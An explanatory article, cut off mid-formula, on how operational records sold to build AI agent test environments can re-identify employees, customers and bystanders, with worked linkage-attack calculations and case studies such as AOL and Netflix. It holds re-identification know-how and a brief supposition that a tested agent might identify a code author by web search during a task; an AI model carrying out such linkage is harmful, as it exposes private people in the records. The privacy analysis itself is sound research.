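# Deanonymization Risks in Operational Logs Used to Build AI Agent Tests

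## Operational records and how they become tests for AI agents

Deanonymization, also called re-identification, means correctly connecting a person to their record in data from which identifiers have been removed. Statisticians have long known this problem from census tables and medical files. It now also concerns developers of AI agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them open files, run commands, send messages and carry out jobs with many steps. To test whether an agent can do office or engineering work, a developer needs a simulated office or engineering department. The most realistic ones are built from the records of real organizations, which contain information about many people.

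Operational telemetry means the records that systems and organizations produce while working. It includes logs, the lines a machine writes as events happen, and job metadata, which record who ran which program, when, on what machine and for how long. It also includes traces, each an ordered record of the steps in one execution by a program or an AI agent. Tickets (requests for help that a support team works through) and chat messages are also telemetry, though almost nobody who writes them expects a stranger to read them.

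### One incident in four records

In an invented example, a program that refreshes an insurance company's staff directory runs out of memory during the night of 12 March. In the morning a claims handler cannot log in to the company's website and opens a ticket. The engineer responsible explains the fault in a chat thread and changes the code before noon. The outline follows an example in 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial daily, in which a login failure leaves an IT ticket, a Slack discussion, an e-mail with the solution and a code change on GitHub. The article argues that this repair, though routine for people, comes close to a complete tutorial for an agent.

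| Record | Content | What names someone | What hints at someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log, 02:14 | Job 88213 failed for lack of memory. User `mjansen`, group `identity-eng`, script in `/home/mjansen/` | The username, which also appears in the file path | The small group, the hour, the unusual memory use |
| Ticket 4471, 08:52 | "Back from leave today and can't log in. Need the Albers file before the hearing at ten." | The requester, Gwen Pritchard; the customer's surname | The Leeds office, the end of the leave, the time of the hearing |
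| Chat thread, 09:05 | "My sync job again. I'm at the children's hospital with my son until ten, can Tobias restart it?" | The display name Marta Jansen; the first name Tobias | The hospital, the son, the hours of absence |
| Code change, 11:40 | Reads the directory in batches; the note attached reads "fixes 4471" | The author's name and e-mail address | The time zone, the style of the code, the ticket number |

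The scheduler log is the easiest of these to clean because it has a fixed layout and a program can delete the user column, but the program must also remove the second copy of the username in the file path. The chat message is much harder because no labeled field marks the information about the health of an employee's child. A filter that looks for names and e-mail addresses would mask "Tobias" but leave the references to the son and the hospital. The number "4471" doesn't name anyone, but it links the code change to the ticket, so anyone who puts a name to one of the two records will find it easier to put a name to the other.

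### From record to test

To turn the incident into a test, a developer first defines a task, which can come almost unchanged from the ticket: restore this employee's access. The developer then picks a cut-off time, say 08:52, and fills a simulated workplace with what existed at that moment, including the code, the directory, the scheduler log and some months of chat and e-mail. The developer hides all later records from the agent because they contain the solution. Jansen's code change and the restored login become the answer key. The agent receives the ticket and attempts the repair. A grader (a program, a person or another model) then checks whether the login works again, or compares the agent's repair with the real one.

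The result is an agent test environment, a simulated or copied workplace in which an AI agent performs tasks and is scored. The industry often calls it a "reinforcement learning gym" or "RL gym". According to Gizmodo, company records are in demand for this use because agents need material that reflects how people get work done, and public web pages contain little of it.

Some of these environments contain no data about real people. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, describes companies that hire developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash for about $20,000 each. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop and train its ChatGPT Agent. Other vendors imitate Slack, Gmail or the sales software Salesforce. An imitation of Slack exposes nobody while it is empty, and the messages added to it can be fictional. *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour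 to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that in a project named Stagecraft, OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI pay 3,000 to 4,000 specialists to invent a persona, set its goals and write tasks that such a person would face.

Using real archives is therefore a choice, and the argument for it is realism. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells AI labs a mock holding company named "Roots" for agents to practice in, told Forbes that "the noise in the real-world environments is required to accurately test models." beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* reproduces the remark in an extract from the April 2026 Forbes article. But in the invented incident, the noise consists of the leave, the hearing and the morning at the hospital, which are the details a careful privacy review would cut first.

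Nobody outside the labs can tell how much the realism is worth. MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

### Work files from contractors

Some real material comes from individual workers. In January 2026 WIRED reported, citing internal documents, that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their current and earlier jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026), each submission pairs a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the file the contractor produced in response, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository. OpenAI wanted the actual files rather than summaries, though it also accepted realistic invented examples.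 Each pair contains the main parts of a test, a task and an answer key, and OpenAI said it wanted a "human baseline" to compare its models against.

OpenAI told the contractors to remove or anonymize personal information, confidential data and unpublished business details, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for guidance. eWeek reports that Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that the lab was "putting itself at great risk" by leaving contractors to judge what is confidential. Brown was thinking of trade secrets, but the concern also applies to personal information. A contractor will recognize a colleague's name in a file, and probably the name of a secret project, but can't know what a later reader could look up about the colleague. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that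 legal experts also warned that scrubbing, by hand or by software, may miss embedded or contextual information, particularly in code and structured data. The username in Jansen's file path is a small example of embedded information.

OpenAI had also looked into acquiring data from businesses that had shut down. According to eWeek, it decided against this because of concerns about fully removing personal information. Other buyers did acquire such data.

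### The market in company archives

When the captioning company cielo24 closed, its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, sold thirteen years of its Slack messages, e-mails, shared files and Jira tickets as AI training data for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups wind down, handled the closure and then built the Asset Hub, a marketplace for such sales. At launch, SimpleClosure offered source code but kept "workspace data", meaning documents and communications, in beta. After cielo24's archive had been sold, SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, told Forbes that workspace data was still in beta because the company removes all personally identifiable information and wanted that difficult process to be "rock solid" before a wider release.

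The trade grew quickly. Landymore wrote in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that in the spring SimpleClosure counted nearly 100 deals over the previous year, worth a little more than $1 million to founders. By October the Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and the company expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of 2026. Individual sums can be modest. Newsroom America relays the case of Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup and received about $25,000 for its code, with perhaps $15,000 still to come for its Google, Notion, Figma and Slack data.

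Buyers also approach companies that have not failed. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, the AI data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts, 科创板日报 reports. Warmly's founder declined. In November, WIRED described brokers who pitch companies on selling their internal files for one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Larger AI companies are interested too. Google bid for the archive of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, and SpaceX has held informal talks about buying the customer and operational records of troubled startups, as Constantin reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026).

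The qualities that raise an archive's price probably also raise its privacy risk. Nick Heiner, who leads the work on agent gyms at Surge AI, another buyer, thinks one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, e-mail and calendars combined if the conversations have variety and depth. But long, varied conversations among the same few people also reveal who has a sick child, who writes in a recognizable way and who is about to resign.

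WIRED found that virtually all the data companies claim no personally identifiable information reaches the models. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, general counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, replied that "it's not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said of the archives, "It's identifiable people." Both the critics' statements and the sellers' assurances are opinions, and only an attempt to identify someone in a cleaned archive could show which side is right.

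### Training, evaluation, or both

Reports on this market use "train" and "test" almost interchangeably, which is understandable because developers can use the same environment for both. In an evaluation, a developer runs the agent on a task and records the score without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the agent on the task many times and uses the scores to adjust the model, making high-scoring behavior more likely. Both need the same workspace, task and grader.

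The stated purposes still differ. The only purpose given in the OpenAI document behind the contractor program is to measure "how well AI models perform", which is evaluation, although Outlook Business writes that the files will help "train and evaluate" models. Stagecraft is for training, as are Surge AI's gyms, where agents practice, and the plan SpaceX has discussed. Agents also practice in micro1's environment, but Ansari defends its realism as necessary for accurate testing, so it plausibly serves both purposes.

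Using the records for training exposes the people in them considerably more than using them for evaluation. Evaluation material sits in a workspace, and the developer can at least list who and what has access to it. Training adds another way for the data to leak, because a model can sometimes reproduce what it learned. Bobby Samuels, chief executive of the data seller Protege, warned Forbes that if anonymization is done badly, companies with access to the data could see what individual people and organizations did, and the data "could leak into model output."

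An archive that a lab bought only for evaluation can still end up in training data. SemiAnalysis reports that labs save the logs of earlier agent runs and use them in later stages of training. If an agent reads Pritchard's ticket during a test, the log of that run contains the ticket. SemiAnalysis describes the practice for copied websites, so applying it to workplaces full of real messages is a small inference.

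### The vocabulary of identification

Suppose the insurance company fails and sells its records, and somebody has to clean them first. A direct identifier is a value that names a person by itself, such as "Gwen Pritchard", an e-mail address or an account number. A quasi-identifier helps identify a person when combined with others, though it names nobody by itself. For example, forty people might work in the Leeds office, but only three of them came back from leave on 12 March, and only one of those three handles claims.

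The simplest treatment is redaction, which deletes or masks the values that a person or program recognizes as sensitive. Pseudonymization replaces each identifier with the same token wherever it occurs, so `mjansen` always becomes `user_417`. This consistency is useful in agent tests because the agent may have to work out who owns a failed job and ask that person about it in the chat, which it can do only if the log and the chat use the same token. The consistency also weakens privacy, because everything `user_417` did in the records remains linked.

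Anonymization is a stricter standard that requires changing the data, and sometimes the conditions of access, until identification is no longer reasonably likely. For the scheduler log, that could mean dropping the user column, rounding times to the day, merging small groups into larger ones and admitting only readers who have signed a contract. Everyday usage is looser, as when Landymore uses "anonymizing" for SimpleClosure's removal of personally identifiable information. Under the stricter definition, that removal is redaction, and whether it amounts to anonymization depends on what an attacker can do with the remaining data.

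Auxiliary information is whatever an attacker already knows or can find outside the released data, such as a professional profile that lists an employer, a former colleague's memory, or a public copy of some of the company's code. A linkage attack matches the released records to that information. In the cleaned archive, `user_417` repaired the directory program at 11:40 on 12 March. If the company once published that program, the public history of the code shows the same change at the same minute, under Marta Jansen's name. The attacker can match the two entries and re-identify `user_417` as Jansen. The code change was already public, but the attacker can now also link her to all the other records under the token, including the message from the hospital.

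Attaching a name to a record in this way is the most familiar harm, but an attacker can learn sensitive information about someone without identifying their record. If, after cleaning, Pritchard's ticket could belong to any of six claims handlers, and all six tickets mention a warning letter from management, a reader who knows that Pritchard was one of the six learns about her letter without knowing which ticket was hers. Learning only that someone is in the data can also reveal sensitive information. If a release consists entirely of tickets from the fraud investigation desk, evidence that the customer Albers appears in it reveals that the insurer was investigating Albers.

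### Who is exposed, and to whom

Employees leave the most material, since they write the messages and run the jobs. Customers appear wherever the work concerned them, as Albers does in a ticket about a login. Other people, like Jansen's son, have no part in the business. In the contractor program, the manager whose instructions form the first half of a submission is in a similar position, because other people decide to upload the instructions and what to remove from them. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should have express consent before selling workers' data, and that no US federal law bans such sales. Even a strict consent rule would protect only the workers, because no employer is going to track down every child, spouse and patient mentioned in a chat.

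The recipient of the data is the attacker best placed to identify people in it. A lab or an environment vendor holds the full archive, can search it freely, and often knows which company it came from. Its contract and lack of motive are the main restraints. An outsider needs a public release, a breach or a model that reveals the data. But some outsiders have excellent auxiliary information. A former colleague who remembers the morning the login failed can recognize Jansen behind `user_417` without any special technique.

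The tested agent is the newest party that could identify people in the records. It has to read the workspace to do its job, reads far faster than a person, and may have a web browser. It can also identify someone without intending to expose them. If a task requires reaching the owner of a failed job, the agent might sensibly search the web for the author of a piece of code, and in doing so complete a linkage attack. The developer keeps the agent's trace, which includes whatever it finds.

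## How a log entry or job record picks out one person

Marta Jansen was easy to find in the cleaned archive because her code change was timestamped to the minute and the public copy had the same timestamp. Attackers usually have vaguer facts, such as a job's approximate size and the week it ran. A few vague facts can still identify someone as surely as one exact fact, because each matches only a fraction of the records and those fractions multiply.

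### Counting chance matches

Suppose a log holds N records and an attacker knows several facts about the one they want. A fraction p1 of all records shares the first fact, a fraction p2 shares the second, and so on. If the facts are independent of each other, the number of records that fit all of them by chance is about

N × p1 × p2 × …

A hypothetical research cluster, a group of machines (nodes) that share work, logs 100,000 jobs in one year. A scientist mentions in a talk that a simulation ran on 96 nodes in the second week of March, and includes the program's name on the slides.

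| Fact the attacker adds | Share of jobs that fit it | Chance matches left |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100,000 |
| 96 nodes | 1 in 500 | 200 |
| Second week of March | 1 in 52 | 3.8 |
| Name of the program | 1 in 50 | 0.08 |

The chance matches are all other people's jobs, so the scientist's own job must be added to them. An attacker who knows the node count and the week therefore has about five candidates. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), a guide to removing identities from medical scans, gives the usual rule that the risk is one divided by the size of the group, or one in five here. If the attacker also knows the program, the scientist's job would be the only one left in about 93 of 100 such searches.

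All this assumes that the scientist's job is in the log. An attacker who isn't sure of that can easily mistake a stranger's job for the scientist's. Suppose someone runs the same kind of search for 1,000 people, of whom only 100 ever used the cluster. For about 93 of those 100, the search correctly returns their job as the only match. But about 64 of the other 900 searches also return exactly one match, which belongs to a stranger, so only 59% of the single matches are right. This uncertainty gives some protection to people in a benchmark built from an excerpt of a company's records. Much of that protection is lost if the company keeps whole months of records and the attacker knows who worked there.

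A bigger log makes people only somewhat harder to identify. The number of chance matches grows in proportion to the number of jobs, so a log needs fifty times as many jobs to offset one more known fact that fits 1 in 50 jobs. As the log grows, people with unusual habits also stay unique much longer than people with common habits. *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023) simulated a system through which Google's Chrome browser tells websites about a visitor's interests. Among 100,000 simulated users, 35–42% still had a profile that nobody else shared, and the chance of sharing a profile rose only roughly with the logarithm of the number of users.

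### When the facts depend on each other

Fields in real logs are rarely independent. Suppose half of all 96-node jobs on the invented cluster run the scientist's program, because few other programs work on so many machines. Learning the program's name then reduces the number of matching strangers from 3.8 to only 1.9, while the simple formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.08.

*IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) contains a real log of 44.7 million jobs at a French physics computing center. Jobs run on several machines only in one partition, a part of the cluster with its own queue, which takes 0.3% of all jobs. An attacker who knows that a job used several machines therefore learns nothing more from the partition's name. If every job in that partition used several machines, about 134,000 jobs would match both details, but multiplying the two 0.3%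 shares would predict only about 400.

Dependence between fields can also help the attacker. Many jobs might run a certain file converter, and many might request 200 gigabytes of memory, but perhaps only one person submits jobs that do both.

The remaining candidates may also belong to a single user. People at the French center usually send jobs in batches, so four matching jobs in one week could well come from the same physicist. If so, the attacker can pick out that physicist's records without knowing which of the four jobs appeared in the talk.

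### What a lasting pseudonym ties together

An attacker often needs only to work out which token belongs to a person, because releases commonly use one token for all of a user's records. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) describes scheduler logs that contained user IDs, job names, working directories and node names. The release dropped the job names and directories but replaced the user IDs with substitutes, because they were considered essential for analysis.

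When a token stays the same over time, as `user_417` did, one correct match exposes every job under it. Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues (2026) report averages of about 7,000 jobs per user on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and 11,000 on Eagle in the United States, in *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*. The French log averages about 47,000 jobs per user in a single year, although one user with 27.9% of all jobs raises that average. For each job, the log gives the submission time, the user's group, and whether the job finished, failed or ran out of memory. If a scientist mentioned one simulation in a talk, a rival could match it to a job and infer when the scientist worked late that year, which projects they abandoned and what mistakes they made.

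The token also makes the first match easier, because an attacker can combine facts from different jobs. Suppose the invented cluster has 1,000 users and one in ten of them starts a job on any given night. If an attacker knows four nights when the scientist started a job, the expected number of other users who match all four is 0.1 (1,000 × (1/10)⁴).

Changing the tokens regularly, the obvious remedy, worked poorly on electricity data. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust* (2024) tested records in which every user received a new pseudonym each week, and a neural network still linked users' records across weeks by consumption patterns alone. Its success fell as the population grew to 67,309. Jobs may be less regular than household electricity use, so these results suggest a risk for job logs but don't measure it.

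### Submission times and working hours

Almost every log line has a time, and an attacker can find the times of a person's activities in many other places. For programmers, the best public source is probably the commit, a saved change to a body of code. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found that commit times reveal working hours over the day and the week, including a dip at lunch. Chat activity at one company supported the result. *20-MAD* (2020) collects two decades of commits from the open-source organizations Mozilla and Apache and links many developers to their activity in the bug tracker. It has usable time zones for 78.7% of the Mozilla commits and 59.8% of the Apache commits.

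An attacker can link records to a person by comparing exact times or general habits. In *Invisible Trails?*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the times of people's public posts with pseudonymous browsing records to find pseudonyms active at the same moments. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* (2015) matched users by their average habits, so the two datasets didn't have to cover the same period.

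These studies didn't use job logs, but the French log records submission times to the second, and Cochard and Simon report that people trigger most of the jobs, so applying the findings to job logs takes a fairly small inference. Gaps in activity can also help identify someone. An attacker can learn from a conference program, a shared calendar or a holiday photo when a person was probably not working, and in the insurance archive Jansen's token has no entries on the morning at the hospital.

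Some publishers replace dates with day numbers. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) recovered the dates for a Japanese dataset of people's movements over 75 unlabeled days. Weekends, public holidays and disruptions were visible in the total activity, and only one 75-day period between January 2015 and April 2024 fit the pattern. Maintenance can leave a similar pattern in a computing center's logs. At the French center, maintenance on four days in 2024 terminated the running jobs, which then went back into the queue. Anyone with the maintenance notices could look for those four interruptions in a log with shifted dates.

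### Resource requests, runtimes and programs

Job records also show how many processors and how much memory and time a user requested, and how much the job actually used. Users tend to submit similar jobs repeatedly. Romero-Ugalde and colleagues predict running times from job names, user details and requested resources, and their predictions are substantially better for jobs that resemble earlier ones. The same repetition could make a job's owner recognizable, although their study didn't test that. The auxiliary information for identifying that person is often published, because scientific papers commonly report how many processors a calculation needed and for how long.

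A user's choice of programs may be even more personal. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) cites earlier work in which 99.4% of smartphone users had a unique pattern of app use. These studies give no equivalent figure for clusters, but many cluster users run software that few others have. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) discusses jobs on American research clusters whose program the monitoring software couldn't name, about 80–90% of which ran the user's own code. If only one person uses a program, a job record that shows the program is enough to identify that person.

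Deleting the program's name helps only if nothing else reveals it. A machine-learning model described in the XDMoD analysis classified jobs by application with better than 90% accuracy. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) identifies programs by the electrical power they draw. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) recognized repeated runs of known software on the supercomputer LUMI, even when the user had given the file a meaningless name. It compared fuzzy hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when a program changes slightly.

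Administrators built these tools to see what runs on their own machines, and most released logs contain neither power curves nor hashes. An attacker would also have to know which programs the target uses. Papers often name them, and *Catch Me If You Can* mentions applications for cluster time as another source, since applicants have to list the programs they expect to run.

### File paths, job names and descriptions of files

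Besides usernames, file paths often contain project or customer names, and so do job names. An attacker can search for these names in public code repositories, laboratory websites and talk titles. Dropping both fields, as the Supercloud dataset does, is sensible but hard to do in an agent test, because the agent must navigate the files.

A compromise is to replace each file with a description, so that Jansen's script becomes "code, authentication module, contains credentials". In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for AI agents. A model in the cloud plans the work from the descriptions alone, and the files stay on the user's machine. To test the descriptions, Yu and colleagues had a simulated attacker try to match each one to the right file among several candidates.

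| What the attacker compares | Correct among 15 files | Correct among 30 files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Type of file | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| Type and function | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| Type, function, contents and sensitivity | 94.1% | 88.3% |

No single field was decisive, but the four together identified the right file in over 88% of trials, even with 30 candidates. Doubling the number of candidates lowered the success rate far more for an attacker who knew only the type than for one who knew all four fields.

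The test identified only files, so an attacker would need another step to get from a file to Jansen, such as finding a public version history that names the author. The simulated attacker also had a full description of every candidate and only 30 files to consider, while real companies have far more. The figures apply to descriptions released without limits, but PlanTwin limits how many fields it discloses about each file, and Yu and colleagues use the result to argue that this limit is necessary.

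### Row counts, byte counts and error messages

An exact count can help identify a person, even though it doesn't describe anyone, because few jobs share the same value. If a job in the log processed 48,213 rows and the row counts are spread over 100,000 possible values, the number narrows the search more than the node count and the week did together. Papers and annual reports contain many such numbers ("our sample comprises 48,213 policyholders"). The French log includes the bytes each job wrote to disk, but nobody monitored that field during collection, so some values may be wrong. None of the work on job logs measures how often a count identifies a user, but a later section describes an attack on agent traces that uses row counts.

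Error messages are less orderly because a failing program tends to print whatever it was handling at the time. A line like "cannot open albers_hearing_march.docx" reveals a customer, a lawsuit and a month, and a court's public schedule might supply the remaining details. *Assessing Data Usefulness for Failure Analysis in Anonymized System Logs* (2018) confirms that the message field in the logs of Taurus, a cluster in Dresden, contains usernames and detailed information about users. *Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits* (2017) examined thirteen months of those logs and classed about 35% of the terms as sensitive under the university's rules. That figure measures how much text needs treatment. The study didn't address how many people an attacker could have identified from that text.

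### Coding style

Jansen's code change may still identify its author after the name is removed, because programmers differ in how they name variables, indent lines and arrange loops. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) trained language models on code by known authors and tested whether they could identify who wrote other samples. The best model correctly attributed 96% of samples by 66 authors of C code on GitHub. On LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, it correctly attributed 74% of samples by 198 authors. LeetCode is the harder test because everyone solves the same problems, often in the same way and in a few lines.

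The best model's accuracy rose from 50% for snippets of up to 50 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) to 82% for snippets of 501 to 1,000 tokens. A one-line repair is therefore much safer than a whole file, but a company's archive contains many whole files.

In these tests the true author was always among the candidates, and the model had already been given other code by each of them. To match those conditions, an attacker would have to collect samples from every engineer who might have written the file. That is realistic if the firm's engineers publish open-source code, but much less so otherwise.

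Companies also make code style more uniform, usually for other reasons. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that attribution methods often assume a human author and become less reliable when someone reformats the code or a tool imposes a standard style. Compiling code into machine instructions removes more of the style, but *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that attribution still succeeds far more often than chance. That paper mainly studies the style of code written by language models. If an engineer has a model write most of a program, the style probably reveals more about the model than about the engineer.

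### Network behavior

Network records show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Before releasing them, publishers usually delete the content and replace the addresses with tokens. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2007), Coull, Wright and colleagues used only public information and the records themselves to attack records anonymized with the most advanced methods of the time.

The attacker first picks out the addresses that occur unusually often, then builds a profile of each one, including the services it offers and how varied its contacts are. Coull and colleagues measured variety with normalized entropy, which is near 0 when one contact dominates and near 1 when traffic is spread evenly over many. Finally, the attacker looks for a real machine that should have the same profile. The researchers ranked three web servers in a Johns Hopkins University department by how often each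 appeared in search results, then matched that ranking to the three tokens with the most varied visitors. All three matches were correct when checked against the original records.

Researchers looked for a particular subnet, a block of related addresses, among 29 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Public address records gave its size, which narrowed the candidates to ten. Six subnets had at least three busy web servers, and two contained a single machine that handled web pages, mail and file transfers. Only one subnet met all three conditions. The researchers had no original records to check this against, so the match remains a guess, though a well-supported one.

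The attack identified between 28.6% and 50% of the significant web servers in the subnets examined, and between 66% and 100% of the mail servers. An unusual machine is easier to identify than one that resembles many others, so a publisher could protect a network by removing its most unusual machines. That would also remove some of the realism that buyers of company archives pay for.

Coull and colleagues identified servers but left open how exposed the clients (the machines people sit at) were. *Privacy Analysis of User Association Logs in a Large-scale Wireless LAN*, by Tan, Yan and colleagues, examined that question for wireless networks, using 62 days of records from Dartmouth College in early 2010. Each record gave a device, the access point (the local transmitter) it connected to, and when the connection started and ended. Access point names included the building and floor, so the log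 showed roughly where people went and when. Tan and colleagues kept the 4,285 users who were active on at least 45 of the days.

They made three assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker has the released log, in which each device has one lasting token and the times are unchanged.
- The attacker has observed the victim's connections for a few days that the released log need not cover. Knowing the buildings may be enough.
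- The attacker knows that the victim is in the log. This is reasonable if a university publishes the records of everyone on its network.

Each token had its own statistical model of how that user moved between access points, given the weekday, time of day, length of stay and neighboring stops. The attacker ran the victim's observed days through all 4,285 models and ranked the tokens by how many access points each model predicted correctly.

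With five or six days of observation, the attack identified 73.2% of users exactly and narrowed 99.7% to at most 20 candidates. With only two days, it still identified 61.7%. Tan and colleagues tried the standard defenses, but each helped only a little. They recorded only the building instead of the access point, replaced 30% of locations with the previous or next one, and added random errors of about an hour to the times.

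This is the strongest evidence here about real people in a system log, but the conditions favored the attacker. The observed days came from the same two months as the rest of the log, when students' timetables hardly change. The study also left out people who used the network irregularly, who would presumably be harder to recognize. Office workers have routines too, so a similar attack on a company's wireless log seems plausible, though it would probably succeed less often after a reorganization or a change of desks.

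AI agents add a newer kind of network trace. When a person works with an agent over an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper can't read the messages but can see the size and timing of the data packets. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize 50 agents from these patterns alone. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.866 out of 1. They also used a person's mix of preferred agents to guess which of twelve occupation groups the person belonged to. For 49 real users, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. An occupation group doesn't identify a person by itself, but an attacker can combine it with other facts to narrow the set of possible people.

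## Released logs whose subjects were identified

Most of the attacks on job logs and network records took place in research projects, where the researchers could choose favorable conditions. Outsiders have also identified people in records that a company or public agency released after removing the names. They succeeded for different reasons. AOL's records contained identifying text that users had typed. Netflix subscribers were recognizable by their unusual combinations of films. New York City disguised its taxi and driver numbers in a way that anyone could undo.

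### Identifying text in AOL's search logs

At the end of July 2006, the internet company AOL put three months of its users' web searches online for researchers. World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), addressed to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), counts 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 user accounts. Each line contained the text of a query and the time it was submitted, to the second. If the user had clicked on a result, the line also gave the result's rank and the website's domain. AOL replaced each user's account name with a number but didn't edit the queries.

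The search logs AOL released identified each user by a number that stayed the same for all three months. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County, and several people with the surname Arnold. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She confirmed that the searches were hers after a reporter read part of the list to her, which makes this identification more certain than most in released data.

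Other identifications were probably correct, but nobody has publicly confirmed them. The complaint cites a Washington Post report that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had identified 10 to 15 people in a confidential document for the FTC. The World Privacy Forum itself found a user who had pasted part of a password reminder e-mail, including the user's own name, into the search box. All the user's queries shared one number, which linked the name to a phone number, a home address, medical problems and a doctor.

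World Privacy Forum describes some ways to identify searchers even if their queries contain no names. A website that knows its registered visitors could compare its own log with the click times in AOL's data, much as an attacker could match Jansen's code change to the public copy. A teacher who assigned an unusual topic could find the student who searched for it and then read that student's other searches.

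Someone who correctly identifies a person in a log can still draw the wrong conclusions about them. Arnold's searches for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar" look like signs of her own poor health, but she told the reporters that she often researched her friends' conditions. A reader of company tickets could easily make the same mistake, since support staff look into other people's problems as part of their job.

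AOL took the data down around August 7, apologized, and said a team hoping to help academic researchers had released it without authorization. But copies were on the file-sharing network BitTorrent by August 8, and a day later websites let anyone search the logs by keyword or user number. AOL's spokesman said of Arnold that there was "not a whole lot we can do."

### Distinctive behavior in the Netflix ratings

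Less than two months later, on October 2, 2006, the DVD rental company Netflix released 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest that offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. Each record gave the film, a score from one to five stars, and the date. In a letter from the FTC to Netflix's lawyers, Mithal (2010) notes that the company had replaced names with numbers and left out addresses and phone numbers. The release contained no free text in which subscribers could have revealed their identities.

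Netflix told its customers that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because the company had released only a small sample and had altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that neither measure offered much protection.

Their attacker starts with a few facts about one subscriber, such as films that a colleague mentioned over coffee and roughly when the colleague watched them. The attacker then gives every record in the release a score:

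score = sum over the known films of w × (closeness of rating + closeness of date)

w = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

Each closeness is highest when the record agrees exactly with what the attacker knows and shrinks as the gap grows, so a wrong date lowers the score without ruling the record out. The weight w favors rare films because a match on an obscure film is much better evidence than a match on a blockbuster. A film that 100 subscribers rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 rated, because log 100,000 is 2.5 times log 100.

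The highest-scoring record isn't necessarily the right one. Netflix had released the ratings of only about one subscriber in eight, so most of the people an attacker might look for weren't in the data, and for them some stranger's record would come first. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore accept the best match only if it clearly beats the second:

(best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores > 1.5

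Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 and the best record scores 1.9. If the runner-up scores 1.2, the gap is 3.5 standard deviations and the attacker accepts the match. If the runner-up scores 1.7, the gap is only one standard deviation and the attacker reports no match. To test the rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov searched for a record, deleted it from the data and searched again. With high probability, the method found the record in the first search and reported no match in the second.

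The results depend on how much the attacker knows at the start.

| What the attacker knows about a subscriber | Records identified uniquely |
|---|---|
| Two films, with ratings, and dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight films, of which two may be wrong, with ratings, and dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, of which two may be wrong, with ratings but no dates | 84% |

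When two films weren't enough to identify a subscriber, they still reduced the uncertainty from 19 bits (roughly 480,000 candidates) to about 3 bits (eight equally likely candidates). The condition in the last row is less demanding than it looks, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved how many facts are enough in a bad case, with reasoning close to the count of chance matches in a job log. Suppose a stranger's record agrees with fewer than half of the target's ratings. A fact picked at random from the target's record then fits the stranger with a probability below 1/2, and m such facts all fit with a probability below (1/2)^m. Among N records, the chance that any stranger of this kind fits every fact is below

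N × (1/2)^m

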